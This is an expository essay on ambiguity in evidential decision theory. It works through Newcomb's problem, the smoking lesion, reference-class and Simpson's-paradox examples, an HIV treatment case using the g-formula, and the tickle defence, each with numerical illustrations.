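# Ambiguity in Evidential Decision Theory: Why Different Specifications Give Different Verdicts

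## What evidential decision theory asks for and what it leaves open

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent should take the act that would be the best news. Arif Ahmed writes in *Evidential Decision Theory*: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should take the act whose effects are best in expectation. The two agree about most everyday choices, because an act's effects are usually what make it good news. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, and philosophers have argued over such cases for more than fifty years.

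Much of that argument assumes that everyone knows what EDT recommends in a given case, but this is often unclear. Two people can apply EDT to the same story, make no arithmetic errors, and get opposite recommendations, because the calculation needs inputs that neither the story nor the theory specifies.

### The formula

EDT assigns each act a value:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a and K) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

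Here a is an act open to the agent, and u(o) is the utility of outcome o, a number for how much the agent wants it. K is the agent's total evidence, meaning everything it has observed by the time of choice, including facts about itself. P(o | a and K) is the probability of o given that evidence and that the agent performs a. The agent works out V for each act and takes the act with the highest V.

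Both the utilities and the probabilities are the agent's own. Ahmed illustrates this for probability with the 2011 Melbourne Cup. Red Cadeaux had never run in the race before, or against its rival Dunaden, so there was no record of past wins in either from which to work out its chance of winning. A bettor could still be 75% confident in Red Cadeaux and 25% confident in Dunaden. If a winning bet on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 to the bettor, a winning bet on Dunaden 10 and a losing bet nothing, the two bets have values of 8 × 0.75 = 6 and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the bettor should back Red Cadeaux. On Ahmed's account, confidence may follow a frequency but need not. Much of the trouble over EDT's verdicts comes from treating confidence and frequency as the same thing.

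The upright bar marks a conditional probability. P(o | a) equals P(o and a) divided by P(a), which is the share of the act's probability in which the outcome also occurs. An example in Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the probabilities of outcomes must be conditional on the act. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing without having studied is worth 5 to her, passing after studying 1, failing without having studied −2 and failing after studying −8. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails, so she might conclude that she shouldn't study. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Weighted by these probabilities, studying is worth 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying is worth 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

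Schwarz's own formula has no K and doesn't need one, because its probabilities are the agent's credences at the time of choice, which already take into account whatever the agent has observed. Including K explicitly guards against a mistake that is easy to make without it: taking P(o | a) from statistics that reflect almost none of what the agent knows.

Following Richard Jeffrey, who wrote the classic exposition of EDT, Schwarz shows that the formula gives an act the same value whether the evaluator divides up the possibilities by outcome, by state of the world or in some other way. The choice of division therefore can't explain why two evaluators reach different verdicts.

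### Screening off

Conditional probabilities change as K grows. A falling barometer needle raises the probability of a storm for someone who knows nothing else about the weather. It doesn't change that probability for someone who already has an exact air pressure reading from another instrument, because the pressure screens off the needle from the storm.

A fact F screens off an act from an outcome o when P(o | a and F) = P(o | F) for each act a the agent might choose. Once the agent knows F, the act gives no further evidence about o, so o no longer affects how the acts compare.

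Extra knowledge can also create a link between events. Two fair coins land independently, but anyone who learns that exactly one came up heads can infer either result from the other. So we can't assume that a fuller K always weakens the link between an act and an outcome.

### Causal decision theory for contrast

CDT keeps the weighted sum but replaces P(o | a and K) with P(o | do(a) and K). Here do(a), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, stands for an intervention that sets the act from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, a falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed it down with a finger. *Causal decision theories*, a short overview, describes the operation without symbols as taking the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

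The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes "auspicious" acts from "efficacious" ones using a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperating is auspicious because it is good evidence that the twin cooperates too, but it is not efficacious because the players have no contact. Schwarz works through a looser version in which a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. If she confesses, she gets five years if her partner confesses too and none if her partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets eight years if her partner confesses and one if her partner stays silent too. Her expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 years if she stays silent. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT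 recommends confessing.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind in 1960. An agent faces a closed box and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

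Suppose, as Schwarz does, that the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct. Taking one box has a value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has a value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, whatever the probabilities, because the predictor has already acted, neither choice can change the contents, and the two boxes together always hold a thousand dollars more than the one.

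People who favour taking one box point out that nearly everyone who did so left with a million, while most of those who took both left with a thousand. Their opponents reply that the one-boxers got rich because of the options they faced. Schwarz gives the example of business-class passengers, who are generally richer than economy passengers, though flying business class makes nobody rich.

EDT's advice here depends on the agent not knowing what the first box contains. Once K includes the contents, whatever they are, taking both boxes is worth a thousand more, so EDT recommends it. In an exercise by Schwarz, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents before the choice unless the agent pays 100,000. Under EDT, the agent should pay, because it can foresee that it would take both boxes after the revelation, which is evidence that the first box is empty. If the 95% figure applies here as well,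 paying and then taking one box is worth 850,000, against 51,000 for refusing.

To critics, this looks like hiding from information. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and based the complaint on Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept the complaint but reject Lewis's argument for it, arguing that other theories, including functional decision theory, share EDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, EDT's preference for one box is not enough by itself to establish the complaint.

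### The smoking lesion

The other standard problem, the smoking lesion, has a precursor in a claim by tobacco companies. Schwarz recounts that when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, the companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. In the problem, a hidden lesion tends to make people smoke and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent enjoys smoking, dreads cancer and does not know whether it has the lesion.

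Let 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it 80% smoke, and of those who don't 20% smoke. Cancer strikes 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. In a population of a thousand the numbers fall out like this:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 160 | 40 |
| Without the lesion | 160 | 640 |
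| Total | 320 | 680 |
| Cancer cases | 160 (50%) | 100 (14.7%) |

An evaluator who puts these frequencies straight into the formula gets

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.50 = −40

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.147 = −14.7

and concludes that EDT recommends abstaining. EDT with population frequencies in place of the agent's own probabilities goes by the name of naive EDT. CDT gives the opposite advice. An intervention on smoking leaves the chance of the lesion at 20%, so the chance of cancer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% either way, and smoking comes out at −16 against −26 for abstaining.

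Most people find the advice to abstain absurd here because giving up cigarettes has no health benefit in this scenario, which is why the smoking lesion has served as a standard objection to EDT. The objection depends on how much higher the agent's probability of cancer is given that it smokes than given that it abstains. Smoking adds a sure 10 to the agent's utility and each percentage point of cancer risk subtracts 1, so EDT recommends abstaining only if this difference exceeds 10 points. In the table it is about 35 points. If the agent learns from a scan whether it has the lesion, the difference falls to zero, because the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. EDT then recommends smoking, which has an expected utility of −80 compared with −90 for abstaining if the agent has the lesion, and 0 compared with −10 if it doesn't.

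In Schwarz's version of the case, which replaces the lesion with a gene, EDT also recommends giving up smoking, with an expected utility of −2 for abstaining and −7 for smoking. Schwarz stipulates the agent's own credences in cancer, 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it doesn't, rather than taking them from population figures. The recommendation does follow from those credences, and the calculation isn't naive, but it remains in doubt whether a sensible agent in that position would have them.

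### Everything the agent has ever observed

The table would suit an insurer who knew only that a client came from this population and smoked. The agent knows much more, including whether tobacco appeals to it, what it has just been thinking about, and that it is about to decide whether to smoke by comparing expected utilities. Most of the people in the table almost certainly did not come to smoke that way.

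EDT requires probabilities that take account of K, the agent's total evidence. To calculate them, the agent would need a prior probability for every hypothesis, assigned before seeing any evidence, and would have to work out how strongly each hypothesis predicted everything the agent has ever observed. This is manageable with three or four variables, but nobody knows how to do it for a real person, whose evidence includes memories and bodily sensations. Any claim about what EDT recommends therefore uses a simpler substitute for K, and is only as reliable as the guess that the full K would give the same answer.

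That guess is fairly safe in Newcomb's problem, provided that nothing in K screens off the act from the prediction. Taking one box comes out ahead once the agent's confidence in the prediction passes 50.05%, so a rough figure is enough. The guess is much riskier in the smoking lesion, because the 35-point difference comes from people whose reasons for smoking may have little in common with the agent's. A modest change in how far their case applies to the agent can bring the difference below 10 points.

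Even the rule about what belongs in K causes confusion. In an online discussion, *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis*, one side argued that EDT ignores prior information such as motives or genes, and the other replied that an agent can observe its preferences and so take them into account. The reply is correct, by the definition of total evidence, for any motive the agent has noticed, but genes are not part of K until the agent learns about them.

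CDT's formula also includes K, but its verdicts in these two problems depend much less on K. To reach CDT's verdict on the smoking lesion, an evaluator only needs to know that smoking does no harm. An evaluator using EDT needs to know how the lesion bears on this particular agent's choice, which CDT can ignore because do(a) removes that influence.

For fixed inputs, EDT's output is unambiguous. Ahmed likens decision theory to a machine that takes in what the agent thinks and wants and produces a recommendation. A defender of EDT may therefore answer that the theory is not at fault, because finding the probabilities is somebody else's job. This answer is fair but limited, because philosophers test EDT on stories, which do not by themselves specify the probabilities it needs.

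### Three gaps

The complaint that EDT is ambiguous can mean at least three things. People often run them together, though each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the story omits facts. The smoking lesion story, as usually told, leaves out how the lesion makes people smoke. The lesion might produce a craving that the agent can feel, distort the agent's reasoning without leaving a trace, or move the agent's hand towards the packet after the agent has decided against smoking. All of these fit the percentages above, and they can lead to different verdicts. Whoever tells the story can easily fix this by adding a sentence.

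A complete story can still leave the probabilities open. Suppose two agents have the same total evidence, including the table, and are both unsure whether people who decide by calculation show the same link between smoking and the lesion as everyone else. Each assigns its own probability w to the hypothesis that its choice is correlated with the lesion as in the population, and the rest to the hypothesis that its choice is independent of the lesion. (Assume each agent considers itself equally likely to smoke under either hypothesis, so that the act is no evidence about which is true.) The difference in cancer risk between smoking and abstaining is then w × 35.3 points, which exceeds 10 only if w is above roughly 0.28. The two agents can therefore both apply EDT correctly and reach different verdicts. With w = 0.5, the values are −28 for smoking and about −20.4 for abstaining, so the agent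 should abstain. With w = 0.2, they are about −20.8 and −23.7, so the agent should smoke.

Whether this is a real gap or only a hard question depends on whether a body of evidence supports exactly one set of probabilities, which philosophers dispute. If it does, at least one of the two agents has made a mistake about w, and EDT with rational probabilities has one verdict, though nobody can compute it. If reasonable agents may start from different priors, EDT gives a verdict on the story only relative to a prior.

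People can also disagree about the form of EDT itself. Suppose that the first box in Newcomb's problem is transparent as well, and that the predictor fills it only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand behind. An agent that sees the million and includes that observation in K gets 1,001,000 from taking both boxes and 1,000,000 from taking only the first, so it should take both. An agent that ranks whole plans before looking finds that planning to leave the thousand behind nearly always goes with a million, so it adopts that plan. Both calculations use the same story and prior. Under the formula above, the agent takes both boxes, because K covers everything observed by the time of choice. Many would regard ranking plans in advance as a different theory, while others treat it as a better form of EDT. Adding detail to the story or arguing about priors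 won't settle this disagreement, because it is about which rule should be called EDT, or which rule is worth following.

### The choices an evaluator has to make

Other people can check a verdict only if it comes with a specification of the prior, the evidence, the options and the moment of evaluation.

1. How do statistics about other people bear on the agent's own probabilities? One line of criticism holds that naive EDT commits a form of selection bias by treating the agent as a random member of the group that acted in the same way.
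2. Which of the agent's urges and thoughts count as evidence? The "tickle defence" of EDT relies on the agent's noticing the urge through which the lesion works.
3. If self-knowledge makes smoking acceptable, does it also screen off the agent's choice from the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so that EDT recommends both boxes?
4. What can the agent conclude when it has no view of what drives its choices?
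5. Is the act the bodily movement, the decision, or something more finely described, such as smoking for a particular reason?
6. Does the agent evaluate before or after taking in its evidence, and does it evaluate one act or a policy, meaning a plan for every observation it might make?
7. If the agent may have copies, or may have forgotten an earlier occasion just like this one, what probabilities should it give to being one copy or another, or to its being one occasion or another, and what does its act indicate about the rest?

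## From statistics about other people to the agent's own probabilities

An evaluator usually estimates P(o | a and K) from a record of how other people fared. This requires choosing a reference class, the group of cases whose frequencies set the agent's probability, and EDT does not specify one. A commenter on the online post *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* complained that "most versions of EDT are underspecified" and that people fill the gaps by intuition. The naive verdict on the smoking lesion comes from using everyone who smokes as the reference class.

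### The selection-bias argument

A stranger who leaves a good sofa out for the bin men is probably well off, because mostly well-off people can afford to do that. But it would be silly to throw out your own sofa in the hope of learning that you are rich. The stranger's act is evidence of wealth because of why people normally throw out good sofas. If you threw yours out to get that evidence, you would know that you were doing it for a different reason.

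Some critics of naive EDT say that it makes the same mistake about smoking, which they call selection bias. This means drawing conclusions about a case from a sample that some process has filled with cases of another kind. Naive EDT treats an agent who smokes as a random draw from all smokers, few of whom came to smoke by comparing expected utilities. On this view, the absurd advice comes from a bad inference from data rather than from EDT itself.

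The critics add that if everyone followed the naive advice, the statistics supporting it would no longer apply to them. In a population of naive EDT agents who don't know whether they have the lesion, all the agents do the same calculation and abstain, so smoking has no link with the lesion among them. The 50% and 14.7% cancer rates must therefore describe people who decide in some other way. If the agents notice this and use frequencies from their own population instead, they no longer have a reason to abstain.

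This step assumes that the lesion does not affect desires. If it made smoking worth 40 instead of 10 to the people who have it, their expected value would be 40 − 50 = −10 for smoking, which is better than −14.7 for abstaining. They would smoke after doing the same naive calculation and the others would not, so the link would survive.

Choosing a reference class to replace the naive one is also hard. The natural suggestion is agents sufficiently similar to this one who acted in sufficiently similar circumstances, but this is vague until someone specifies which similarities matter. Requiring similarity in every respect would leave only the agent, who hasn't acted yet, so there would be no statistics to use.

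The agent also cannot discard data about people who decide differently. Suppose that everyone known to have fallen off a cliff was drunk. A sober agent who calculates expected utilities is not much like them, but it still should not conclude that it can safely step off. The death rate among people who fall carries over to the agent because a fall is deadly regardless of what led to it. The rate of lesions among smokers may not carry over, because it depends on why those people smoke. The agent therefore has to judge, for each frequency, whether it would stay the same if people came to the act in a different way.

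### Beliefs about a random person and about the decision maker

Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT in the 1980s, distinguished an agent's beliefs about a random person from its beliefs about itself. An agent may be sure that a randomly chosen smoker has a 50% chance of cancer. It may also think that its own chance is 26% whether it smokes or not. These beliefs are consistent because the agent has evidence about itself that it lacks about the random smoker. EDT's formula uses only the agent's beliefs about itself.

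According to *Impartiality and causal decision theory* (1988), one premise of Eells's defence is that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this. We wouldn't assume this about a randomly chosen smoker. The premise alone doesn't make smoking acceptable, because a lesion could still influence the choice through the agent's desires.

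The online post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* draws almost the same distinction in the language of probability. The outcome in EDT's formula is the result of this act by this agent. Other people's outcomes are separate variables, even if the same word, "cancer", describes them all. The agent may have observed thousands of other people's outcomes, but it hasn't observed its own, so it has to estimate P(o | a) from what it knows. EDT doesn't specify how to make this estimate, and according to the post, the agent is free to use a causal model.

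### A treatment example

Medical records show how much the choice of reference class can matter. Suppose that a hospital has treated some patients with a certain disease and left others untreated, with these results:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 14 of 20 died (70%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| All cases | 41 of 100 died (41%) | 22 of 100 died (22%) |

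Treated patients did better among the severe cases and among the mild cases, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder because it made doctors more likely to treat and patients more likely to die.

A new patient arrives, and the doctor has to decide before the test for severity comes back. Naive EDT compares 41% with 22% and recommends withholding treatment. Yet it would recommend treatment whether the test showed a severe case or a mild one.

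The doctor's own probabilities are different. Half of all patients are severe cases, and since she doesn't know whether this patient is one of them, her choice can't depend on severity. Learning that she will treat the patient would therefore leave the probability of a severe case at 50%. The probability of death is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5% if she treats and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% if she doesn't, so EDT recommends treatment. The raw 41% comes from the same death rates for treated patients, weighted 80 to 20 because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases.

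Perhaps she suspects she has picked up some sign of severity without noticing. As in the smoking lesion, let w be her probability that her choice tracks severity just as earlier doctors' choices did. If she is equally likely to treat whether or not her choice tracks severity in this way, the risk of death is 27.5 + 13.5w per cent with treatment and 40 − 18w per cent without it. EDT recommends treatment if w is below about 0.40.

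A critic of *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* raised the same paradox about a vaccine that protects two groups, one of which is at higher risk and seeks vaccination more often. Two defenders of EDT gave incompatible answers. One corrected the critic's figures and calculated that a survey would find infection in 26.9% of vaccinated people and 14.7% of unvaccinated people. But for a child with a 20% chance of belonging to the high-risk group, the risk was 13.2% with the vaccine and 16.8% without it, so EDT recommends vaccination. The other, the post's author, was willing to refuse the vaccine, assuming that the parent knew only the survey's conditional frequencies. That assumption leaves out nearly everything a real parent knows about why people get vaccinated, so the parent has no grounds for preferring one reference class to another.

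### The HIV drug case

In the treatment example, the doctor could get the right answer by averaging over severity. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, challenged defenders of EDT with a case in which this method fails too. The case concerns HAART, a combination of HIV drugs.

Real HIV data have the feature that makes the case hard. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes how doctors, before a change of policy in 2016, started treatment only once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, had dropped below a threshold. Treatment then raised the count, and the count guided later treatment. Shpitser's version has four steps:

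1. A random draw settles whether a patient gets a first dose.
2. Some time later, a doctor measures a vital sign. It depends on the first dose and on the patient's underlying health, which nobody can observe.
3. The doctor decides whether to give a second dose, following a known policy based on the vital sign.
4. The patient survives or dies, depending on both doses and on underlying health.

Shpitser gave no figures, but invented ones can show the difficulty. Let half of 1,600 patients be frail and half robust. Without any drug, 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones would die, and each dose lowers either figure by 5 points. After a first dose, half of the frail patients and none of the robust ones have a poor vital sign. Without it, all of the frail patients and half of the robust ones do. The doctor gives the second dose to 90% of patients with a poor sign and 10% of those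 with a good one. The records then look like this:

| First dose | Vital sign | Patients | Deaths with second dose | Deaths without second dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Poor | 200 | 126 of 180 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Given | Good | 600 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 189 of 540 (35%) |
| Withheld | Poor | 600 | 297 of 540 (55%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Withheld | Good | 200 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

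Giving everyone both doses would lower the death rate from 50% to 40%. Raw conditioning suggests the opposite, because 144 of the 240 patients who had both doses died (60%), compared with 72 of the 240 who had neither (30%). Doctors gave the second dose mainly to patients with a poor vital sign, who were more often frail.

Ordinary adjustment compares patients with the same vital sign and then averages the results, weighting each vital sign by how common it is in the whole population. Half of all patients had a poor sign, so the method gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% for both doses and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for neither. This is also wrong. The true figures happen to be the reverse, 40% for both doses and 50% for neither.

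*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why holding such a variable fixed can mislead. One is that it can create a link between the earlier treatment and other causes of the outcome. Two coin tosses become linked in the same way when you learn that exactly one landed heads, because you can then infer either result from the other. In the table, every patient with a poor vital sign after a first dose is frail, while a third of those with a poor sign and no first dose are robust. Comparing these groups makes the drug look harmful because the treated patients are frailer on average.

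The other reason is that holding the variable fixed hides any benefit the earlier treatment brings by improving that variable. This doesn't affect the invented figures, in which the vital sign doesn't itself affect the risk of death. It would matter if a low CD4 count directly made patients more likely to die.

The g-formula, which the statistician James Robins introduced, corrects the weights:

P(death under a₀ and a₁) = Σ P(death | a₀, l, a₁) × P(l | a₀), summed over the values l of the vital sign

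Here a₀ and a₁ indicate whether the patient gets the first and the second dose. Ordinary adjustment would use P(l) in place of P(l | a₀). With a first dose, a quarter of patients have a poor vital sign, so the risk with both doses is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. Without a first dose, three quarters have a poor vital sign, so the risk with neither dose is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Both figures are correct even though nobody has observed which patients are frail.

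According to *gfoRmula*, an article about software for the method, the formula's result equals the effect of a treatment plan only under assumptions that the data can't test. One is that researchers have measured enough variables to deal with confounding. Shpitser's case meets the formula's requirements because the first dose is random and the policy for the second is known.

### Whether this is causal decision theory under another name

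Shpitser asked for a rule, stated in terms of the recorded variables, by which EDT would recommend the drug. On Shpitser's reading, EDT compares the death rate of patients who had the drug (60%) with that of patients who didn't (30%), so it recommends against a drug that helps everyone. An evaluator who uses the g-formula gets the right answer, but the formula comes from the theory of causal effects. In the discussion of *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, critics said that letting EDT use the formula makes the distinction between EDT and CDT meaningless.

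One critic there added that defenders of EDT rely on the decision maker's intuition about which correlations belong in the reference class. Intuition may be enough for a person in a small example, but a medical model can have hundreds of variables, and a computer program has no such intuition.

Defenders reply that Shpitser has conditioned on the wrong thing. At the second stage, the doctor is considering the proposition "I, having seen this vital sign, give this patient the second dose", not choosing between being a patient who had both doses and being one who had neither. EDT requires her to condition on what she has seen as well as on the act.

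She can then work backwards. In every row of the table, the death rate is 5 percentage points lower with the second dose, so she will give it whatever the vital sign turns out to be. At the first stage she hasn't seen the sign, so she averages over it. If she gives the first dose, the risk of death is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. If she withholds it and gives only the second, the risk is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 15% = 45%. EDT therefore recommends both doses.

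This calculation applies the g-formula one decision at a time. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* writes the formula as nested averages. The innermost average is conditional on the whole history of treatment and measurements, and each further average is conditional on the history up to an earlier stage. The doctor averages in the same order and never uses do(a).

But she relies on knowledge that isn't in the table. She uses 70% and 75% as her own probabilities for a patient who has had a first dose and has a poor vital sign. That is reasonable only if the 180 earlier patients who got a second dose were no sicker than the 20 who didn't. If doctors had also based the decision on how pale a patient looked, the 180 might have been sicker, which would have made the figures useless to her. She can rule this out because she knows the policy those doctors followed. She also assumes that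 her own choices reveal nothing about the patient's health beyond what the vital sign shows.

The smaller treatment table shows that such knowledge can reverse a verdict. Suppose the numbers are the same, but doctors chose patients for treatment at random and recorded severity a week later, and the treatment had turned mild cases into severe ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 80 became severe cases, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated. A doctor who knows this should expect a new patient to face a 41% risk of death with treatment and 22% without it. EDT now recommends withholding treatment, although the same table supported treatment before.

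So the defenders' reply does depend on causal knowledge, or at least on knowledge of how the records came about, which people normally express in causal terms. EDT still differs from CDT because its formula doesn't use do(a). Beliefs about causes can be part of K, and they affect the verdict by changing the probability of each outcome given the act. With the same causal beliefs, EDT and CDT agree about the drug but disagree about Newcomb's problem.

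In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober also maintain that the assumptions EDT needs are not about the nature of causality. Unlike Eells's earlier defence of EDT, theirs does not assume that a common cause screens off its effects from one another.

An idea from Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour helps explain where the theories disagree. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* reconstructs it as a proposal to keep EDT's rule but treat the agent's options as interventions, so that a choice is normally no evidence about anything it doesn't affect. The doctor has good reason to see her choice this way, because nothing she hasn't observed about the patient influences it. The agent in Newcomb's problem has no such reason, because the predictor has a record of foreseeing choices like this one. Stern also argues that calling a choice an intervention isn't enough by itself to rule out such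 evidence, because an agent can reasonably treat two things as evidence of each other while believing that neither affects the other.

The charge of relabelling does count against some revisions of EDT. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for features correlated with the act but causally independent of it. If the test shows that EDT would mislead, the agent replaces its conditional credences with fictive ones, set equal to each other. The agent is then using causal knowledge to override what it believes, whereas the doctor used it to work out what to believe.

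CDT can't get its verdict from the table alone either, because it also needs a causal graph, and more than one graph can fit the same records. Its advantage is that, once someone supplies a graph, known procedures can calculate the effect of an act if the records are sufficient to determine it. EDT has no comparable procedure for moving from frequencies to the agent's own probabilities, and the critic who worried about computer programs is right that this matters in large problems.

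### When doing nothing is best

Many defences of EDT amount to conditioning on confounders until the misleading correlation disappears. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this can't always reproduce good causal reasoning. Suppose that your computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes, and that you don't know how to repair computers. With no repair shop nearby, you should leave it alone. Vassend traces this verdict to two claims:

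- Leaving the computer alone does not change the probability that it will work.
- Any attempt to repair it lowers that probability.

Vassend translates them into EDT's terms by comparing conditional probabilities with the unconditional one. The first becomes P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and the second becomes P(works | attempt repair) < P(works). These can't both be true of someone who might attempt a repair. P(works) is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each act is, so if one equals P(works), the other can't be below it. Conditioning on confounders doesn't help, because confounding isn't the source of the inconsistency.

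CDT avoids the conflict by using more than one probability distribution. One distribution describes the undisturbed system, and each intervention produces another. Doing nothing leaves the original distribution in place, so both claims can be true.

Vassend claims that the conflict holds even for agents who assign no probabilities to their own acts, provided that their other probabilities are consistent with some distribution over those acts. That condition is slightly too weak for the proof. It allows a distribution on which the agent is certain to leave the computer alone, in which case P(works) equals P(works | leave alone) and both claims can be true. The proof must also assume that attempting a repair has positive probability. Most people who are still deciding would accept this, so the gap doesn't remove the problem.

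A better reply for the evidentialist is to reject the translation of the first claim. In Vassend's example, the computer has failed about once every three weeks, so it has a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week. The reference class for that figure is weeks in which nobody tried to repair the computer, so 2/3 is the value of P(works | leave alone) rather than P(works). If an attempted repair would cut the chance to 1/3, and the owner is 10% likely to attempt one, then P(works) is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. EDT compares 2/3 with 1/3 and recommends leaving the computer alone.

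Vassend considers a reply along these lines and sees two drawbacks. The owner can no longer match P(works) to the observed frequency, and the owner's belief about the computer depends on beliefs about the owner's future acts. The second consequence seems right, however. Whichever decision theory they accept, someone who may be about to open the case with a screwdriver should be less confident that the computer will work next week than someone who will not touch it.

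Vassend also stresses that people often reach the verdict without exact probabilities. The evidentialist can allow for this too, since the owner needs to know only that the past frequency applies if nobody interferes and that the chance is lower if somebody does.

Vassend also objects that if evidentialists may adopt whatever conditional probabilities they like, they can set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)) and copy CDT's verdict in every case. But EDT requires the agent to use its actual probabilities, given its total evidence. Someone who trusts the predictor in Newcomb's problem can't honestly assign the million the same probability whether they take one box or both.

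Vassend is right that evidentialists must explain which conditional probabilities are justified, and that in the computer case the explanation depends on beliefs about what repairs do. This is a serious problem for anyone who adopts EDT to rid decision making of causal notions, as Vassend says many of its early defenders hoped to do. It is a much smaller problem for someone who holds only that agents should rank acts by conditional expected utility.

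## Counting the agent's own urges and thoughts as evidence

Someone deciding whether to smoke usually knows whether they want a cigarette. Population statistics leave this out, but K includes it. Once an evaluator adds a craving to K, evidential decision theory can stop recommending abstinence in the smoking lesion case. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much the agent knows about its own mind, because the case description rarely specifies this.

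### The tickle defence

Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge, and people can tell when they have it. The urge is the "tickle" that gives the tickle defence of EDT its name. The defence has four steps:

1. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge. So among people who feel the urge, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it, and the same holds among people who don't feel it.
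2. Statistical independence runs in both directions. So among people who feel the urge, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have the lesion, and again the same holds among the rest.
3. The agent notices whether it feels the urge before it chooses, so this fact is part of K.
4. Given K, smoking is no evidence of the lesion or of cancer, and only the enjoyment of smoking separates the two acts.

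To add this to the earlier numbers, let 87.5% of people with the lesion feel the urge, and 12.5% of people without it. Of those who feel the urge 90% smoke, and of the rest 10% smoke. The original smoking rates still hold. Among people with the lesion, 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 80% smoke, and among the others 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 20% do. A population of two thousand looks like this:

| | People | With the lesion | Risk of cancer |
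|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smoke | 495 | 315 (63.6%) | 60.9% |
| Urge, abstain | 55 | 35 (63.6%) | 60.9% |
| No urge, smoke | 145 | 5 (3.4%) | 12.8% |
| No urge, abstain | 1,305 | 45 (3.4%) | 12.8% |

Half of all smokers still get cancer, compared with 14.7% of abstainers. But this is because 77% of smokers felt the urge and only 4% of abstainers did. Smoking is still worth +10 and cancer −100, so an agent that feels the urge gets

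V(smoke) = 10 − 60.9 = −50.9

V(abstain) = −60.9

and an agent that doesn't feel it gets

V(smoke) = 10 − 12.8 = −2.8

V(abstain) = −12.8

Feeling the urge is very bad news, but the agent receives this news before it chooses. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by a margin of exactly 10, the value of smoking.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, separates the two assumptions that the defence needs. The agent must believe that the lesion causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, and it must know its own desires.

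A small failure of the first assumption can reverse the verdict. Suppose the lesion also influences smoking in a way nobody can feel, so that among people with the urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke but only 80% of those without it. Then 66.3% of the smokers in this group have the lesion, against 46.7% of the abstainers. Their cancer risks are 63.1% and 47.3%, so the values are −53.1 for smoking and −47.3 for abstaining, and EDT recommends abstaining again. Anyone who relies on the tickle defence should therefore check whether the act would still shift the probability of the lesion after the agent has taken its urge into account, even if the urge explains most of the correlation.

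Bas van Fraassen proposed a version in which the faulty gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replied that the agent then chooses only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. This reply depends on what counts as the act.

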